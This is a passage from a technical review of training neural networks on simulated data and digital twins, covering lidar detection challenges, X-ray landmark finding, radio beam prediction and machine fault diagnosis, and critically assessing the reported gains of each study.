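Yoshida and colleagues tested far more combinations, pretraining networks on each of 43 simulated properties and fine-tuning them on each of 61 measured ones. They judged that 635 of the 2,623 pairs (24%) scaled, an unsurprising rate given that many of the others paired properties with little physical connection. More usefully, a simulated property sometimes helped to predict a measured one that the simulations could not compute. For instance, the simulated size of the coiled chains helped to predict the stress at which a plastic starts to deform permanently.

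They present these results as support for the principle that "more is better", but meeting their criterion for scaling is weak evidence for it. They counted a pair as scaling if the area under its fitted curve, between 100 and 100,000 simulations, was at least 5% smaller than the area under the flat line for training on measurements alone. A curve that dropped by 6% at the start and then stayed level would also count.

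Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into position using camera images (*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*). With 10, 50 and 150 real demonstrations alone, the arm succeeded in 2, 10 and 20 of 20 real trials, respectively. Adding up to 2,000 simulated demonstrations, mixed in the best proportion they tried, raised the first two results to 14 and 19. Simulation helped greatly, but even 2,000 simulated demonstrations did not make up for having only 10 real ones.

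Wei and colleagues traced longer curves by replacing the real world with a second simulator that had different physics and lighting, which allowed 200 trials per network. The success rate rose with more simulated demonstrations and then levelled off, and adding demonstrations from the second simulator raised that plateau. They suggest that simulation fills in situations missing from the real data, and that further examples add little once those gaps are filled.

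They also fitted power laws to the network's error on demonstrations from the second simulator. With 2,000 simulated demonstrations and 50 from the second simulator, the exponents imply that one more demonstration from the second simulator is worth about 48 simulated ones if error is measured by the training loss, or 82 if it is measured by the squared error in the predicted movements. The exchange rate therefore depends on the error measure as well as on the amounts of data. These power laws have no floor, but the success rate did level off, so a lower prediction error does not guarantee that the robot will succeed more often.

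When engineers mix synthetic images into the real training set instead of pretraining on them, error can also start rising again as more are added, which Mikami and colleagues' formula does not allow. *RailSyn* (2026) added generated images to a fixed set of real ones to train nine detectors of obstacles on railway tracks. All nine improved, but the best number of added images ranged from 100 to 500 depending on the detector. *Deep Learning-Based Tracking and Lineage Reconstruction of Ligament Breakup* (2026), which studies liquid threads that break into droplets, started with 250 real images. Adding 250 synthetic ones raised the detection score from 0.770 to 0.858, while adding 1,000 raised it to only 0.849. With 37 test images, the difference between those two scores could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the additional 750 images helped.

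The learning curve flattens similarly when networks train only on simulated images. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) tested detectors of industrial parts on real photographs and found diminishing returns as the training set approached 4,000 images.

### From a database to a single machine

None of these ratios of simulated to real samples comes from a digital twin. The polymer databases are general collections of simulations in which each sample is a different material. Adding samples therefore adds new chemistry, and because the simulation's error varies between polymers, some of it can average out. A twin of one machine repeats the same error in every sample, so its learning curve would probably flatten sooner unless the engineer also randomizes the twin's parameters.

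The robot studies come somewhat closer to digital twins, because they simulate a particular task. *Robot Learning with Super-Linear Scaling* (Villasevil, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports scaling laws for three real tasks, both with no real demonstrations of the new scene and with a few. Its method can also adapt a trained robot to a particular scene from a video scan, which is in effect a one-off copy of that scene.

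The small and large sets of simulated clips for the roadside speed camera give two points on the learning curve for a model of one real site. If C were zero, α would be about 0.11, and matching the network trained on real video would take around 19 billion simulated clips. If C were 2.5 km/h, no number of simulated clips would be enough. Two points are not enough to distinguish these cases, but in both, simulating more clips is not a practical way to match the network trained on real video.

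## Networks trained on simulated sensor data and tested on real scenes

The speed camera experiment did not measure the effect of each of the twin's flaws separately. In a 2026 competition for another roadside sensor, teams had to detect road users at two real junctions with networks that had never trained on real examples. Some teams published how much each correction to the simulated data improved their results.

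### The UrbanTwin challenge

A lidar measures the position of one point on a surface from each laser echo, and a full sweep produces a frame, a cloud of many thousands of points. The detector has to draw a three-dimensional box around every road user in the cloud and classify each one. Labelling enough frames by hand to train the detector is slow, and a new junction needs new labels.

In *UCF UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge*, Shahbaz and Agarwal chose two junctions with public lidar recordings, one in Hannover (the LUMPI dataset) and one in Los Angeles (V2X-Real). Teams had to train their detectors on synthetic data alone, then ran them on 50 real frames from each site. They also submitted 50 synthetic frames, which the organizers scored for realism.

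Teams could generate their own data or start from the organizers' twins. In *UrbanTwin*, Shahbaz and Agarwal (2025) describe how they built these twins from satellite imagery and public road maps in CARLA, the simulator used for the speed camera. They gave the simulated lidars the same specifications and positions as the real ones and generated random traffic that followed the real lanes and signals. They did not update the simulations afterwards, so strictly speaking these are digital models rather than digital twins.

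The scoring of a box depends on its intersection over union with a labelled box, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. A box counts as correct if this ratio is at least 0.5. The scoring program sorts all boxes of one class by the detector's confidence and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the precision averaged over 40 levels of recall, so a detector that finds every object before making a mistake scores 1. The mean over all classes is called mAP, and the final score is

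combined score = 0.6 × min(1, mAP/0.7) + 0.4 × realism.

### Where the twin differed from the street

*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (Chen and Kuo, 2026) describes the entry that won the Hannover track with a combined score of 0.554. Chen and Kuo trained every network on a laptop and spent most of their effort finding differences between the twin and the real junction.

The Hannover twin contained no walking pedestrians, so one of the seven classes had no training examples. Shahbaz and Agarwal had left pedestrians out because CARLA's pedestrian models did not match real ones well enough. Chen and Kuo built substitutes from capsules and ellipsoids, and gave each one about as many lidar points as a real pedestrian has at the same distance. On 100 labelled frames from the same recording session as the test frames, the final system reached an AP of 0.37 for people, about a quarter of its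 total AP over the seven classes.

The twin's frames had about 220,000 points and the test frames 50,000, so Chen and Kuo discarded points from the twin's frames at random. Afterwards, the twin's cars had only about half as many points as real cars at the same distance. They were also too small, at 3.4 by 1.4 m and 1.2 m high, compared with 4.0 by 1.8 m and 1.5 m high for real cars.

Such differences in size use up most of the scoring tolerance. If a detector draws a box with the dimensions of the twin's car and centres it perfectly inside the real car's box, the intersection over union is only 0.53, so almost any error in position causes a miss. For trucks in Los Angeles, the median size was 5.2 × 2.1 × 2.1 m in the twin and 7.8 × 2.8 × 2.6 m in reality, which gives an intersection over union of at most 0.40. A detector that learned the twin's truck size exactly would miss a typical real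 truck however well it placed the box.

In *Multi-source Collaborative Training and Class-aware Fusion for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR 3D Detection*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the same problem with pedestrians in an earlier edition of the challenge. Their synthetic pedestrians were 1.84 m long and the real ones 0.74 m, which limited the ratio to about 0.35. The synthetic ones were probably cyclists, whom the Los Angeles labels count as pedestrians. Training on resized and thinned-out pedestrians raised pedestrian AP from zero to 0.14 on a local test.

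The Hannover twin's origin was also about 1.25 m away from the real sensor's. Chen and Kuo shifted the frames to match, but they report no separate gain for this or for reducing the number of points to 50,000. For other changes, they compared the gain on labelled validation frames with the gain on the test frames:

| Change | Site and class | AP gain, validation | AP gain, test | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
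| Real median size and corrected height for car boxes | Hannover, cars | 0.041 | 0.027 | 66% |
| Larger boxes for trucks | Los Angeles, trucks | 0.17 | 0.076 | 45% |
| Simulated groups of pedestrians | Los Angeles, pedestrians | 0.019 | 0.025 | 132% |
| Less confidence in detections that recur at one spot | Hannover, people | 0.086 | 0.041 | 48% |
| Same change | Hannover, bicycles | 0.092 | 0.022 | 24% |
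| Refitted truck lengths (later dropped) | Hannover, trucks | 0.096 | −0.021 | None |

The first two changes resized the detector's boxes after training. Chen and Kuo later resized the objects in the training data and gave them a realistic number of points. On validation frames, this raised the car AP of three individual networks by about 0.07 each, but the whole system gained only 0.016.

Reducing confidence in detections that recur at the same spot required no labels. A roadside sensor does not move, so a detector that mistakes a pole for a person repeats the mistake in almost every frame. In the Hannover validation frames, 60% of false detections of people were at spots where the detector reported a person at least half the time, compared with 19% of true detections.

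Chen and Kuo found that corrections of systematic differences typically kept between a quarter and three quarters of their validation gain on the test. Choices that depended on a few particular objects did worse, as the refitted truck lengths show. A sensor at one junction records the same few trucks repeatedly, so a hundred labelled trucks may be only a handful of vehicles. The choice of validation frames also mattered. The system's car AP was 0.88 on the original validation frames, but 0.65 on both the test and the validation frames from the test session. Chen and Kuo chose the last round of changes on the test-session frames, and those changes kept about 85% of their gain.

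### How much real data the winners used

Chen and Kuo trained their networks without any real examples, as the rules required. But they took object sizes, point counts and typical box errors from labelled real frames, and used several hundred such frames to choose among networks and settings. Some of the frames in the last round were only three frames away from a test frame. They acknowledge that this round measures performance in one recording session, not at other places or times.

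An engineer with little real data would not have these labels. They could get some of the information from the car dimensions that manufacturers publish and from unlabelled frames, which show where the points fall. The labellers' habits are harder to guess. In Hannover, the box around a bicycle includes its rider, and a third of the boxes labelled as people are the size of a bicycle with a rider.

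The winning system's mAP in Hannover was 0.205. On the 100 frames from the test session, its AP was 0.67 for cars, 0.37 for people and 0.20 for bicycles, but below 0.10 for motorcycles, buses, trucks and vans. Some of the error comes from the test data rather than the twin. In those frames, 21% of the car labels and 36% of the truck labels contained no lidar points, so no detector could have found these vehicles.

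### What the realism score rewards

Detection contributed about 0.18 of the winning score of 0.55 in Hannover, and realism contributed the rest. To measure realism, the organizers pooled the 50 synthetic frames, drew 10,000 points at random and compared their positions with those of 10,000 points from real frames. The realism score combines four measures of distance between the two sets.

Compared with real frames, unaltered frames from the twin scored 0.589. Chen and Kuo divided the space into small cells and filled each one with the average number of points it has in unlabelled real frames. About 29% of the points came from the twin, and they placed the rest at random within the cells. The resulting frames scored 0.947, compared with 0.949 between two sets of real frames. The method added 0.14 to the combined score, their largest single gain, although it did not make individual cars or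 pedestrians more realistic. Luo and colleagues reached 0.887 by compressing the height of their frames by 15%, which also made every person in them 15% shorter.

In both entries, the frames used to score realism were separate from the training data, so the score could not measure the quality of the training data. Chen and Kuo point out that it measures which parts of the space contain points and captures little about the objects. An engineer could use such a score to find a misplaced sensor or a missing building, but it is a poor predictor of whether a twin will train a good detector.

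### The winning entry in Los Angeles

Kumar and Soni (2026), in *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)*, describe an entry that shared first place in Los Angeles with a combined score of 0.895. Its realism score was almost the same as that of Chen and Kuo's entry, which came fifth there with 0.810. It won on detection, with an mAP of 0.600 against 0.501. (These figures are not comparable with Hannover's, because the Los Angeles track has three broad classes.)

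Kumar and Soni wanted their training data to reproduce what the sensor sees rather than the whole junction, so they did not use the organizers' twin. They used unlabelled real scans to estimate, for each laser direction, how far away the echo usually comes from and how often there is none. These estimates gave them a background into which they placed simulated road users, removing the background points that each one would hide. The result resembles a mixed twin, with a background learned from recordings and objects from a simulator.

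Kumar and Soni's largest reported gain came from correcting for the tilt of the real sensor. The sensor leans by about 6.5°, whereas the ground in the synthetic frames was level. At a distance of 40 m, that tilt puts the ground about 4.6 m too high or too low. They fitted a plane to the ground in each real scan and rotated the scan until the plane was level. This raised mAP on a set of labelled real frames from 0.158 to 0.372 without any change to the networks. Combining several networks, each run at several assumed ground heights, later raised it from 0.493 to 0.563.

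The two teams disagree about the length of real trucks in Los Angeles. Kumar and Soni shortened their simulated trucks because real ones were typically about 6 m long, while Chen and Kuo lengthened theirs towards a real median of 7.8 m. The difference may arise because the teams used different labelled frames, and Kumar and Soni found that one parked truck dominated theirs. A median size can be unreliable when it comes from a few vehicles.

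Some of the gains would be of little use in traffic monitoring. Kumar and Soni added several low-confidence boxes of different sizes around each detected pedestrian, which raised pedestrian AP by about 0.04 on their development frames. Chen and Kuo copied boxes from the van, bus and truck lists into the car list, which gained 0.034 on the test. Both methods work because AP hardly penalizes wrong boxes ranked lowest by confidence, but a system that counts road users would have to remove those boxes.

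### The claim that a twin beat real data

Neither winning team compared its system with one trained on real frames, but the organizers had made such a comparison before the challenge. Shahbaz and Agarwal reported in *High-Fidelity Digital Twins for Bridging the Sim2Real Gap in LiDAR-Based ITS Perception* (2025) that a detector trained on their Hannover twin outperformed the same detector trained on real data by 4.8%.

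Shahbaz and Agarwal tested two detectors with the same design and settings on real frames, with cars as the only class. The AP was 0.447 after training on the twin and 0.427 after training on real frames, a difference of 0.02, or about 5% in relative terms. But the twin supplied 10,000 frames and the real recording 8,120. With the 80/20 split into training and test frames they describe, the twin-trained detector had 23% more training examples, and they attribute the gain to these additional examples.

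They also report only one training run for each detector. When Kumar and Soni measured the effect of levelling, they estimated the noise from a single training run at about 0.03 in mAP. Their data and detector were different, but this suggests that a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

The real-trained detector also looks weak. It had thousands of labelled frames from the junction where it was tested, yet it detected cars much less well than Chen and Kuo's twin-trained system, which reached a car AP of about 0.65 on the challenge frames. The comparison is rough, because the test frames differed and Chen and Kuo combined several networks and used statistics from real labels. Still, its score of 0.427 is probably far below what a well-trained detector could reach with the real data. The experiment shows only that the two data sets gave similar results with one training recipe,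 not that a twin can replace real data.

*UrbanTwin* (Shahbaz and Agarwal) compares a detector trained on digital-twin data with scores that the creators of a real Los Angeles dataset had published for other detectors. It describes the results as on par with real data and sometimes better. However, the training methods differed as well as the data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the twin.

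Shahbaz and Agarwal also supported their claim by measuring how similar the Hannover twin's frames were to real ones. On all four measures, the twin was closer to the Hannover recordings than to recordings from two other sites. The average box volume was 10.1 m³ in the twin and 12.2 m³ in reality, which they treated as part of a strong overall match. The difference was probably an early sign of the size errors that Chen and Kuo later had to correct.

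### X-rays with the patient's position held constant

Medical imaging allows a more controlled comparison of physics-based and data-driven simulation with real images of the same patients. The task is to find anatomical landmarks, such as points on the pelvis, in X-ray images taken during surgery. Hospitals do not normally label these images, so training data are scarce.

A common method is to simulate X-rays from a CT scan, a three-dimensional image built from X-rays, by calculating how much of each ray the body would absorb on its way to the detector. The landmarks' positions in the scan give the labels. In the 2023 SyntheX study, Gao and colleagues trained networks on simulated X-rays with randomized appearance. *2D Versus 3D Diffusion for In Silico Training* (Rapuri, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that these networks performed as well as or better than networks trained on real X-rays.

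Rapuri and colleagues tested whether learned image generators could replace real CT scans. They used 366 real X-rays of six cadavers and made three synthetic versions with matching camera positions. For the first, they applied the absorption calculation to the cadavers' real CT scans, and for the second, they applied it to CT scans produced by a generator. For the third, a generator produced the X-rays directly, guided by the projected outlines of the bones. They trained each network on real or synthetic X-rays of five cadavers and tested it on real X-rays of the sixth.

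The network outputs a heatmap of each landmark's likely position. The table gives the average error in millimetres. Rapuri and colleagues included only landmarks whose heatmap matched the correct one closely enough, and they repeated the calculation with strict, medium and loose thresholds.

| Training images | Strict | Medium | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 4.9 | 9.5 | 18.9 |
| Calculated from real CT scans | 7.8 | 12.3 | 17.9 |
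| Calculated from generated CT scans | 5.8 | 12.4 | 23.6 |
| Drawn by an image generator | 4.4 | 12.2 | 25.4 |

Rapuri and colleagues emphasize the strict column, where the image generator has the lowest error, although its lead over real X-rays is within the margin of error. But the strict threshold removes the landmarks the network got badly wrong, and nobody can apply it during an operation because it depends on knowing the right answer. The loose column includes more difficult landmarks. There, the calculation from real CT scans does about as well as real X-rays, and both generated sources are clearly worse. With only six cadavers, even this ranking might not hold for other patients.

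They then tested what happens with more data, using the cadaver that was hardest to analyse. For each patient, they produced 500 views at angles close to the original ones. With images calculated from real CT scans, the error at the medium threshold fell from 11.1 to 6.0 mm, and at the loose one from 12.7 to 9.7 mm. With the image generator, it rose from 7.6 to 10.1 mm at the medium threshold and fell from 16.8 to 15.1 mm at the loose one. (The paper describes a larger improvement for the generator, but it compares the result for this one cadaver with an earlier average over all six.)

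This fits the theory about what physics adds. The absorption calculation is as valid at a new angle as at an old one, whereas the image generator learned how X-rays look only from about 300 real images. The generator also needed real CT scans, from which Rapuri and colleagues took the bone outlines. They suggest that a computer model of the human body could supply the outlines instead, but they did not test this.

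### A radio twin and the 15% claim

For a surgeon's network, the expensive part is the labels. In radio networks, it is often the measurements themselves, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SynthSoM-Twin*, claim that a twin can save more than 85% of them. They modelled two roads in Tempe, Arizona, where earlier researchers had recorded radio signals together with camera, lidar and radar data. From the recordings, they worked out where each vehicle and pedestrian was at every moment and moved simulated ones along the same paths. (They did this once, so it is a replay of past traffic and not a continuously updated twin.)

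Their networks used the camera, lidar and radar data to predict path loss (the weakening of the signal between transmitter and receiver) and the power on each of 64 antenna beams, which shows the best beam to use. The beam task resembles the beam-prediction experiment described earlier, but has more beams and many more inputs.

The 85% claim is based on beam prediction at the suburban site. Chen and colleagues trained networks on data from the twin, then fine-tuned them on short stretches of real data. With about 500 real snapshots, all four network designs performed about as well as networks trained on 6,000 real snapshots and no twin data. They therefore needed roughly 8% of the real data, well within the claimed "less than 15%".

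But this does not show how much of the saving was due to the twin. If a network trained on 500 real snapshots alone performs nearly as well as one trained on 6,000, the twin saved very little. Chen and colleagues say that networks trained only on real data improved with more data, but they do not report the performance at 500 snapshots. In the earlier beam experiment, about 100 real positions were enough without any twin. The twin also required real camera and lidar recordings of the traffic, so the saving applies at most to the radio measurements.

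Another of their tests more directly supports using a twin. For path loss at the urban site, they compared training on simulated traffic as dense as the real traffic with training on lighter and heavier traffic. Predictions on real data were worse when the simulated traffic was either lighter or heavier. Vehicles block and reflect radio waves, so a network trained on an emptier or busier street learns the wrong mixture of conditions, even if the buildings are placed correctly.

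### Why robots that walk need less real data

The networks in all these tests interpret a scene without changing it, whereas a robot's network also acts on the scene, so an error can affect everything the robot senses next. Walking robots have still been among the clearest successes of transfer from simulation, although this feedback might be expected to make transfer harder. Aljalbout and colleagues credit simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. These simulators have been used to train four-legged robots to walk reliably over difficult terrain and, more recently, to develop controllers for two-legged robots.

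Running so many robots lets engineers give each one different friction, weight and ground to walk on. Randomization made the spring detector less sensitive because the detector had to tell a fault from normal variation. A walking robot's task is easier because it does not need to know the exact friction of the ground. If a foot slips, the robot can sense the movement and correct it with the next step, and a foot that lands two centimetres from the intended spot usually does no harm. The simulation still has to include the relevant disturbances. For example, Aljalbout and colleagues note that a battery's voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors just when the robot needs to move quickly, and that simulators rarely model this.

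Errors matter more when a robot handles objects, because a small error in position or grip can make an object tip or slide out of reach, and the robot may not get a second attempt. The forces are also harder to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a contact can switch between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, simulators replace these effects with simpler models, such as contact at single points, which can produce false forces and unstable grasps.

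The robot experiments in earlier sections mostly fit this explanation, since the arm that pushed a puck and the one that pushed a T-shaped block both did better with real data. But the robot trained on varied virtual cabinets usually opened a real door without any real data, perhaps because a hinge keeps the door on the right path even when the robot pulls at a slightly wrong angle. Aljalbout and colleagues also list successful transfers for rearranging objects on a table and for assembly.

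Randomization may not be enough when transfer fails because of the contact model. If the simulator treats every object as rigid, the training data will contain no examples of a gripper holding something soft, however many friction values are simulated.

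## Fault diagnosis: twins that supply failures nobody has recorded

Researchers could test the lidar and X-ray networks because real cars and X-rays exist in large numbers, even if few have labels. A machine that has never failed provides no real faults to train or test a network on. Twins are therefore most useful for fault diagnosis, but the networks trained on them are also hardest to check there.

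A detector's false-alarm rate is easy to measure, since ordinary operation supplies plenty of healthy recordings, but the share of faults it misses is harder to measure because faults are rare. To be 95% confident that a detector catches at least 90% of faults, an engineer must see it catch 29 out of 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At the disconnector's rate of one major failure in about 345 years, a fleet of 1,000 units would take ten years to produce 29 failures. Researchers therefore damage machines on purpose or imitate the damage, and most of the evidence comes from test rigs.

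### How a damaged bearing produces its signal

Much of this research concerns rolling bearings, which support rotating shafts. Steel balls, held apart by a cage, roll between an inner ring on the shaft and an outer ring in the housing. If a small pit forms in the outer ring, each ball hits it in passing and makes the housing vibrate briefly.

The geometry determines how often the impacts come. Take n balls of diameter d, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter D, and a shaft that turns f times a second. If the balls roll without slipping and press straight outwards, the number of impacts per second is

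- (n/2) × f × (1 − d/D) for a pit in the outer ring,
- (n/2) × f × (1 + d/D) for a pit in the inner ring,
- (D/d) × f × (1 − d²/D²) for a damaged ball, which strikes both rings each time it spins.

With nine balls, d/D = 0.2 and 30 turns a second, these rates are 108, 162 and 144.

A dynamic model also computes the strength and shape of the vibration. It treats the shaft and rings as masses and calculates the force on each ball from how far the rings squeeze it. In Hertz's theory of elastic contact, this force grows with the compression to the power 1.5, so doubling the compression gives about 2.8 times the force. When a ball reaches the pit, the model subtracts the pit's depth from the compression. The force drops and then returns abruptly, which sets off the vibration. *Research on Digital Twin Modeling and Fault Diagnosis Methods for Rolling Bearings* (Fan, Zhao and Li, 2025) combined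 a bearing model with models of the drive and load ends and added noise to imitate real operation.

Engineers know the number of balls exactly but are much less sure of other parameters. Stiffness sets the frequency of the vibration after each impact, and damping sets how fast it dies away. Both depend on details such as the oil film and the fit of the rings. As the vibration travels through the housing to the sensor, every joint weakens some frequencies more than others. The balls also slip a little. If slip slows the cage by 1%, the outer-ring rate falls from 108 to 106.9 impacts per second, while the inner-ring rate rises from 162 to 163.1.

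A single wrong parameter can therefore shift two fault classes in opposite directions. Errors in the load also affect some classes more than others. A pit in the outer ring stays in one place, so under a steady load its impacts are about equally strong. A pit in the inner ring passes through the heavily loaded part of the bearing once per turn, so its impacts grow and fade 30 times a second. A damaged ball travels round with the cage about 12 times a second, so its impacts vary at that rate. A twin with the wrong distribution of load around the bearing will get this variation wrong for inner-ring and ball faults, but may still reproduce an outer-ring fault well. Healthy signals contain no such impacts, so the gap between simulated and real ones comes mostly from background vibration that the twin leaves out.

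### Training a network to ignore the difference

Domain adaptation is a family of methods for making a network trained on one source of data work on another. A popular version is adversarial, which Moradi and Groth (2020), in *On the application of transfer learning in prognostics and health management*, illustrate with a simulated gearbox and a real one. It trains three networks together:

1. A feature extractor turns each signal, simulated or real, into a list of numbers called features.
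2. A classifier learns to identify the fault from the features of simulated signals, which have labels.
3. A discriminator learns to tell from the features whether a signal came from the twin or the machine.

Each training step adjusts the discriminator's weights to reduce its mistakes. It then reverses the sign of that correction before passing it to the feature extractor, so the extractor's weights change in the direction that increases the discriminator's mistakes. The classifier's correction reaches the extractor with its normal sign, which preserves information about faults. If training succeeds, simulated and real features become indistinguishable and the classifier works on both.

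This reduces the divergence in the general bound for classifiers, but not λ. The features of real ball faults could end up among those of simulated inner-ring faults, and the discriminator would still be unable to tell real data from simulated data. Moradi and Groth likewise warn that the discriminator ignores the boundaries between classes, so features near those boundaries can be ambiguous.

The real signals don't need labels, but they do need to include faults. If a quarter of the simulated examples are healthy, the rest have one of three faults, and all the real recordings are healthy, then any signal that looks faulty must have come from the twin. The extractor can only keep the discriminator from distinguishing the two sources by making simulated faults look healthy, which destroys the information that the classifier needs. Most twin-based methods still rely on a considerable amount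 of unlabelled data from the real machine, as Xia and colleagues point out, but a machine that has never failed can't provide recordings of faults.

### A learned correction for bearing faults

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* that no single fixed correction can suit every fault, because the gap between simulation and reality differs from fault to fault. They learn an adaptive correction using reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results.

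Wang and colleagues first train a feature extractor on signals from a bearing model like the one above. The correcting program then takes the averages and spreads of the simulated and real features and outputs four numbers that shift and rescale the simulated features. Its reward rises when the simulated and real features overlap more and when the fault classes stay further apart. Finally, they train the extractor and a new classifier on a mixture in which all of the healthy examples and 45% of the fault examples are real.

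The main test uses XJTU-SY, a public set of vibration recordings from bearings that ran until they failed. The network has to tell healthy bearings from inner-ring, outer-ring and ball faults.

| Version | Accuracy on real recordings |
|---|---|
| No training in the twin beforehand | 79.1% |
| Extractor trained in the twin | 80.3% |
| The same, with a fixed correction | 82.0% |
| Learned correction | 88.1% |
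| Learned correction, extra training terms and class weights | 90.5% |

Training in the twin added about one percentage point, while replacing the fixed correction with the learned one added six. However, every version mixed real and simulated faults in the last stage, and Wang and colleagues did not train a network on the real examples alone. Perhaps the uncorrected simulated examples did harm that the learned correction mostly undid. Wang and colleagues also report the share of real examples but not their number. It is also unclear how the correction adapts to each fault, since their formula applies the same shift and scale to every simulated example in a batch.

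The system relied heavily on real faults. When Wang and colleagues cut the real share of the fault examples from 70% to 10%, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 81.7%. At 10%, the network recognized 92% of healthy examples but only 69% of ball faults. About a third of the examples it classified as healthy were faulty, which is an expensive kind of mistake in maintenance.

They then froze the extractors and trained only a simple classifier on recordings from other bearings. On the widely used collection from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), an extractor with random weights reached 89.1%, better than the one trained in the twin (86.1%) and the one with the learned correction (85.5%). The CWRU faults therefore seem rather easy to tell apart. The complete system reached 92.8%, but it had also trained on real faults from XJTU-SY. On a slow, heavily loaded slewing bearing, a type found in cranes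 and excavators, the extractor trained in the twin reached 78.0%, compared with 74.4% for the random one. Simulation seems to have helped there, although the defects were machined.

### One to ten real examples of each fault

Xia and colleagues used far less real data. They gave the network one, three, five or ten labelled measurements for each of four conditions of their electric motor (healthy and three kinds of fault). Each measurement covered 0.2 seconds of motor current.

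Their method compares each new signal with a typical example of every condition. The feature extractor turns each of the few labelled signals for a condition into a point, and the average of these points is the condition's prototype. It also turns the new signal into a point, and the probability that the signal belongs to a condition is proportional to e^(−distance to that condition's prototype). If the distances to the four prototypes are 1, 3, 4 and 4, the probabilities are about 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%.

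The extractor is trained to do this on simulated data from the twin. Each round uses a few simulated examples to form the prototypes, and training moves other simulated examples closer to the correct prototypes. For the real motor, Xia and colleagues add an adaptation stage that pulls real examples towards the twin's prototypes and simulated examples towards the real prototypes. The twin's prototypes are stable because they come from many simulations, while the real prototypes are noisier but describe the actual motor. They also create extra points by adding random variation around the real examples. The final classification uses the real prototypes.

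The extractor also has a module that places successive cycles of the current side by side, which makes small differences between them easier to detect. The table gives accuracy on real measurements, averaged over the four amounts of labelled data. Guessing would give 25%.

| Motor speed (rpm) | Plain extractor, no adaptation | With cycle module, no adaptation | With cycle module and adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
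| 1,200 | 73.1% | 80.1% | 80.6% |
| 2,400 | 37.5% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| 2,700 | 83.6% | 85.9% | 86.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the cycle module. With that module in place, adaptation raised accuracy in seven of the twelve combinations of speed and data and lowered it in five. With only one labelled example per condition, the hardest case and the one the method was designed for, adaptation lowered accuracy slightly at two of the three speeds. It helped more when the extractor was weaker. Without the cycle module, it raised accuracy at 2,400 rpm from 37.5% to 57.3%.

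Xia and colleagues also compared their method with eight others for learning from few examples. Theirs was generally more accurate, though one of the others did slightly better at 2,700 rpm with one example and with five. All eight had trained on the same simulated data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the twin contributed.

The method also needs at least one real, labelled example of every fault. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend it for known faults on a motor with its own twin, not for faults nobody has recorded.

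### Why damage is easier to detect than to locate

For structures such as wings and bridges, engineers also want to know where the damage is. Conen, Raddatz and Wende (2024) studied this at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in *Train on Synthetic*, using classical statistical models instead of neural networks. They clamped one end of a 550 mm aluminium beam, which stood in for a wing, and hung weights of up to 1 kg from the other end. Gauges at three points along the beam measured strain, which is how much the surface stretches or shrinks.

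A real crack would have spoiled the beam for further tests, so the researchers imitated damage by placing a narrow metal support under it. This stiffens the beam, whereas a crack would weaken it. They set up 2,345 simulations, some of which failed to run, with different loads, support widths and positions, and measured about 90 combinations on the rig.

Models trained on simulations reportedly distinguished damaged from undamaged beams almost perfectly, but the evidence is weak. Only three of the roughly 90 real cases were undamaged (the ones with no support), so always answering "damaged" would have been right about 97% of the time. Two of the four models also have a reported accuracy of 0.9996. This is impossible with about 90 test cases, where a single mistake would lower accuracy to 0.989, so the test probably included simulated cases.

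The results for location are clearer. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always gives the average position.

| Training data | Test data | Best R² | Smallest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 0.98 | 12 mm |
| Real | Real | 0.98 | 14 mm |
| Simulated | Real | −1.24 | 156 mm |

Always guessing the average position would have given an error of about 110 mm. Every transferred model did worse, and the worst had an error of 261 mm.

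A simplified version of the beam shows why location is so sensitive. Suppose a rigid support just touches the unloaded beam, and a gauge at the clamp reads 100% when the weight hangs from the unsupported beam. With a support at a fraction p of the way from the clamp to the weight, the reading becomes

−50% × (1 − p).

The reading lies between −50% and 0 wherever the support is, far from 100%, so detection still works when the twin has large errors. Finding the position means calculating p from the reading. All possible positions fall within those 50 percentage points, so an error of 5 points shifts the estimate by a tenth of the distance to the weight, or 54 mm.

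Suppose the real support is 0.1 mm higher than the simulated one. With the 1 kg weight and a support halfway along, the reading is −44% instead of −25%. A model trained on the simulation would still correctly report damage, but it would place the support 70 mm from the clamp instead of 270 mm. For comparison, the middle of the beam sags by about 0.3 mm under its own weight. Conen and colleagues could not determine whether the simulation or the rig was at fault. They thought the most likely cause on the rig was a problem with the artificial damage, and they mention that its height was difficult to set.

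Networks trained on simulated data can sometimes locate damage in real structures. In *Damage Localization in Mechanical Structures Based on a Virtual Sensor Approach*, Merzak, Saoutieff and colleagues used a network trained on simulated strains to locate notches in a real structure. *Semi-supervised anomaly detection*, a 2025 study of an aircraft spoiler panel, trained only on simulated strains from the undamaged panel. It correctly separated damaged from undamaged measurements on the real panel and narrowed each damage down to an area, which is less exact than a position in millimetres. This approach is less demanding for the twin, which has to simulate only healthy behaviour, and engineers can check that against a healthy panel.

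### What the test rigs leave untested

A network may score well on a bearing rig because it has learned to recognize individual bearings. Every bearing has small peculiarities, and if recordings from the same faulty bearing appear in both training and test data, a network can memorize those peculiarities together with the fault label. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with 48 invented bearings. The best possible accuracy on new bearings was 90.3%, but a simple classifier scored higher when the test samples came from bearings it had trained on.

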